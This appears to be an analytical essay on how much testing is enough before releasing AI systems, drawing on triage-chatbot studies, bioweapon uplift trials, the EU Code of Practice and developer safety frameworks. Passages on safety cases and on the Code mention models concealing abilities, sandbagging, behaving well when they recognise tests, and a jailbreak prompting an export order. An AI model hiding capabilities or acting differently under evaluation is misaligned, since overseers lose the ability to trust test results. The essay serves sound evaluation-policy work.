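A regulator who counts only the harm from release sets the right-hand side of the inequality to zero, which makes the acceptable probability zero too. No test can meet that standard, so the regulator will never approve anything. To decide how much testing is enough, the regulator must also count what is lost by withholding the system.

Suppose a triage tool would get 200 people a month to hospital in time who would otherwise have stayed at home, and would wrongly reassure 50 who would otherwise have gone. Keeping the tool off the market for a year while researchers run a better trial would leave 1,800 more people without timely care than releasing it would. The 50 are easier to notice because each has a transcript showing the bad advice, while nobody can identify the 200. If the figures were reversed, the same delay would leave 1,800 fewer people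 without timely care. The delay is worthwhile if the trial has a good enough chance of showing which figures are correct.

Restrictions on dangerous abilities also have drawbacks. Riegler and colleagues describe a case from June 2026, when a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic complied by switching both off for every customer. The company believed the government had issued the order because of a jailbreak that consisted essentially of asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws seemed fairly simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government lifted the order about three weeks later, after its own researchers tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong.

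A comparison with other public models would have shown whether the jailbreak added anything, and it would have been a small burden compared with three weeks without the models. The government may still have been right to act first, because losing the models for three weeks would have been a minor loss if the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared.

### Effort that matches the user

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that elicitation only needs to aim for the level of performance relevant to what the test is meant to measure, which need not be the most the model can do. It recommends using average scores to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk.

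Two tests could have identical records apart from the task, each showing that a model succeeds under one prompt in ten. If the task is triage and patients' wording varies about as much as the test prompts did, the tool fails nine patients in ten, even though one prompt worked. If the task is writing attack code, an attacker can try all ten prompts, so the tester has found a dangerous ability.

For a tool meant for patients, testers should recruit people like those patients, leave their prompts unchanged and include any help the product itself gives, such as follow-up questions. Too much elicitation is as bad here as too little. For a claim about misuse, testers should be at least as capable and persistent as the attackers the claim covers, and have the same tools.

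This is the most practical of the four answers, but it depends on developers being honest about who the user is. A developer can make almost any test look sufficient by assuming an attacker who gives up after an hour. A health company could similarly describe its typical user as calm and articulate. The best protection is to write a description of the assumed user before testing starts, in enough detail that an outsider could object to it.

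### Safety that does not rest on inability

Some researchers argue that no amount of testing effort can establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model may conceal what it can do, users may find better methods after release, and the best models now pass many of the hardest tests. They conclude that a developer should assume its model has the ability and show that the model is safe anyway. Stelling and colleagues note that a safety case can instead argue that controls would prevent harm even from a capable model, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

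If there is a 10% chance that a capable model would hide its ability perfectly, testing can detect a capable model at most 90% of the time. If the odds that the model is capable are even before testing, then by the cost table, no amount of behavioural testing would justify release when a wrong release is more than ten times as bad as a wrong refusal. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the ratio is surely far higher.

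But the alternatives also rest partly on null results. A developer who says its safeguards will hold is relying on red teams that failed to get past them, and the critic can ask how hard those teams tried. A developer who says its model is unlikely to attempt harm is relying on tests in which the model behaved well, perhaps because it recognised them as tests. Dropping the inability claim therefore moves the question about effort to a different test, but the developer gains a second layer of protection. If there is a 10% chance that the model has the ability and an independent 10% chance that the safeguards fail, the chance of both is 1%.

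Abandoning inability arguments is excessive for a model far below the danger threshold. If a model can't follow a simple laboratory protocol even with training and good tools, few people would insist on expensive safeguards against its making a virus. The case for abandoning these arguments becomes strong when a model is close to the threshold, because testers could then miss the dangerous ability even if their elicitation fell only modestly short.

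### What the EU Code asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, contains the most detailed public rules on elicitation. Its safety chapter applies to the models that pose the largest risks. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, thought the chapter might indicate future global norms. Signing is voluntary, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce against them since 2 August 2026.

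Developers who sign the Code agree to:

- use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise both underelicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging;
- match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model;
- match the way people are expected to use it, including the scaffolds and tools of planned products;
- give testers access to the version with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for reruns, and engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that lower scores artificially;
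- bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already accepted or an early search finds nobody suitable.

The Code mostly follows the principle of matching testing effort to the user's, and it applies this to attackers and ordinary customers alike. Its requirement for outside evaluators adds some of the extra caution that inductive risk would justify. A developer that can't find outside evaluators must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

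The Code also says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, twice as long as METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1.

Twenty days may still be much less than an attacker would spend. The Code leaves the developer to decide which misuse actors are relevant, but it describes one group of outsiders who might attack the developer itself as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. Ten people working for four months put in 40 person-months, compared with about five for a team of five testers working for 20 business days. A developer worried about misuse by a group of that size could follow the Code's suggestion on testing time and still fall well short of its rule on matching attackers.

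Another weak point is the exemption for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher, or only negligibly higher, than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. Newer models tend to gain more from large running budgets, so a new model could score no higher than an old one on a short test but higher on a long one. The Commission asks for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover measurement errors but doesn't say how wide.

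Soon after the Code appeared, many developers were not reporting this kind of work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes a table comparing eight developers' reports with the elicitation rule. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described what they had done. Google DeepMind gave its model 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI mentioned extra training, scaffolds and prompting but did not specify which tests it used them in. The table lists "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Those five may have done the work without publishing it, and the table covers models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about what they do today.

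### What developers ask of themselves

According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's earlier method included using 1% of compute for elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer below the danger threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science was not mature enough to say exactly how large the buffer should be. This is a fair criticism of fixed figures, but it is much harder for an outsider to check whether Anthropic matched a hypothetical adversary's efforts than whether it spent 1% of compute.

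Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 still allowed the company to release a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The current version asks for a "strong argument" about risk. For the risk that a misaligned model sabotages its developer, the policy says that this argument may at first depend heavily on the model's limited abilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument is expected to combine capability tests, monitoring, restrictions and evidence about the model's inclinations. This gradual move away from arguments from inability fits the evidence better than relying on them indefinitely or rejecting them from the start.

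The policy also specifies attackers' skills and resources. One threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Another concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. Each risk report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, so the benefits lost by withholding a model also count. However, the "strong argument" is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone.

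OpenAI comes closest to giving up inability claims, at least for its strongest models. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company saying that it treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. The framework requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a system with "High" capability, and also during development if the system reaches "Critical". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

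Once a developer concedes that its model has an ability, it can no longer base its safety case on the model's inability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists other grounds, which are alignment, isolated test environments, safeguards that block misuse, and monitoring. These take a lot of resources. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20% and that the company was rewriting the framework.

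Breaking such a policy can lead to fines. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 allows up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. It is unclear what would count as a violation, though a promise to make a strong argument is harder to break than a promise to spend 1% of compute.

### A checklist for academic papers

Academic failure studies have no equivalent of the EU Code. *Frontier Lag* proposes VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist of what authors should report about the model they tested and how they elicited its abilities. It is meant to supplement existing checklists for medical AI and to stand alone for the many studies they don't cover, in which someone tries a named model on a practical task. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to enforce it and funders to make it a condition of grants. They also ask funders to pay for access to models, which would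 help teams that test an old or cheap model because they can't afford the best one.

VERSIO-AI is closest to the principle of equal standards, because authors would report the same details whether the model did well or badly. But it sets no minimum testing effort. A team could complete all 13 items after asking an outdated chatbot a single bare question, and the checklist would only ensure that readers knew this. Gringras and Salahshoor accept that the checklist can't show whether a missing detail would have changed the result. Version 1.2 is still a candidate, which they opened for 60 days of public comment.

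### A triage claim and a weapons claim

The same five questions apply to a claim that a chatbot fails at triage and a claim that a model can't help novices make a virus. The answers below draw on the Mount Sinai study of ChatGPT Health and Active Site's laboratory trial.

| Question | Triage | Novice weapons |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is the claim? | ChatGPT Health tells too many people with emergencies to wait | AI does not greatly increase a novice's chance of making a virus |
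| Who is the user? | A worried person at home | A determined novice, perhaps with many months to practise |
| Which model, and when? | ChatGPT Health in early 2026, which OpenAI may have changed since | The leading models of mid-2025 |
| What detection rate did anyone show? | None in the study, but GPT-5.2 later passed all 16 variants of one asthma case | About 36% for a doubling of the odds of success and 73% for a tripling |
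| What rerun would change the verdict? | Full conversations with ChatGPT Health about many different emergencies | A larger trial with current models, practised novices and a group with a human tutor |

The triage study supports a warning about the particular mistakes it found. That warning is about what the tool does when patients use it, so they can take it seriously without proof that the model lacks an ability. The study does not support a general rate of missed emergencies, since its headline figure came from four cases, and it does not show that the underlying model is incapable.

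A good rerun would use 60 different emergencies instead of 16 versions of each of four. The researchers would write the patient's answers to likely follow-up questions in advance, and doctors would judge the final advice. If ChatGPT Health missed none of the 60, its true miss rate on such cases would probably be below 5%, and the original warning would be out of date or a product of the test format. If it still missed 20, OpenAI could no longer blame the lack of conversation. The rerun would also need minor complaints, to check that ChatGPT Health wasn't avoiding misses by sending everyone to hospital.

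The weapons claim needs much more testing. Suppose a regulator thinks wrongly clearing a model would be 100 times as bad as wrongly restricting it, and starts with a 50% probability that AI triples a novice's odds of success. Testing would have to lower that probability to about 1% before the regulator should clear the model. The laboratory trial's null result lowered it only to about 22%, which would be low enough only if wrongly clearing the model were less than about 3.5 times as bad as wrongly restricting it.

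To reach 1% with a single trial, the researchers would need about a 99% chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard approximation, that would take roughly 280 people per group, compared with about 77 in the original, if novices without AI succeeded as rarely as before. The original cost $1.9 million, so the larger trial might cost about $7 million if costs rose in proportion. A null result still wouldn't rule out a smaller effect, or an effect on attackers who practise for longer than the participants did.

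A developer could spend that money, but new models would be on sale before the trial ended. It makes more sense to treat the trial as one piece of evidence and put strong safeguards on any model that might give substantial help. For triage, a decisive rerun could take only weeks, so there is little reason to settle for the present evidence.

### Who should run the test again

Whoever publishes a result has the first duty to support it with evidence. It is reasonable to ask an academic team to report the exact prompts, the date, the model and the full answers, and to draw a conclusion no broader than the test. It is less reasonable to expect the team to try every set-up that a company might later suggest.

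Whoever controls the system should run the next test. Riegler and colleagues argue that the duty to assess an AI system belongs to the party that controls it, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do. In the triage dispute, that party is OpenAI, which can run any version of ChatGPT Health in any format. The independent team that reran the cases could not access the tool in its region. If a hospital builds its own chatbot on someone else's model, the duty should fall to whichever party wrote the instructions and chose the tools, either the hospital or its supplier. Riegler and colleagues note that the EU's legal categories, such as provider and deployer, do not clearly cover whoever assembles the software around a model.

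By the same reasoning, a developer that claims its model can't help people build weapons should have to answer the objection that its test was too weak, even when an outsider raises it. The developer is making the safety claim, and often nobody else can test an unreleased model or one without safeguards. But developers have a reason to prefer weak tests, so the developer should pay to rerun the test and provide access, while outside evaluators choose the methods and report the result.

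OpenAI would have a similar conflict of interest in a triage rerun, because it could try several formats and publish the best result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends preregistration, in which testers settle their methods and review draft reports before they start work on the model. A rerun that followed a public plan and used cases that outside doctors wrote and kept secret until the test would be much more convincing than a figure from OpenAI's own internal testing.

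### When the objection loses force

Some objections don't require rerunning the test. If the record shows that a bug cut off the instructions, or that the puzzle had no solution, the failure was never good evidence. It is also unfair to demand a rerun from an outsider who has no access to the model. If a critic points out that a developer made only one attempt at each task, the complaint is valid until the developer shows that one attempt was enough.

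The objection is weaker when the person making it could easily run the test but has not. Suppose a company claims that its tool does better in real conversations. If the company is right, it would probably like to prove this, so say there is a 70% chance that it would publish a good result within six months. If it is wrong, say the chance is 10%, because a flawed or lucky test might still come out well. Six months of silence then multiplies the odds that the company is right by 0.3/0.9, or one third, so someone who began at 50% should now think it 25% likely. The percentages are only illustrations, and a company might stay silent for legal reasons or because it has moved on to a new model, but silence is still some evidence against the claim when the company could have run the test.

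An objection should also count for less if it names no particular change. "Better prompting would have helped" is compatible with any result, whereas other people can test "it would have caught this if it could ask for a blood sugar reading". If the model still fails, the objector can propose another change, but each failed proposal makes the next one less likely to succeed. After free-text answers failed to improve triage on the original cases, OpenAI's defenders could no longer argue that ordinary prose was enough, though they could still argue for full conversations, which that experiment didn't test.

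The objector should get more time when the test takes longer. A few weeks is enough to run some vignettes through a chatbot, while a laboratory trial can take more than a year. In the meantime, people can act on the evidence they have, and how much evidence they need depends on what is at stake for them. A patient can ignore the chatbot and call a doctor, and a regulator can require safeguards until the developer has shown that its test would have found the ability if the model had it.
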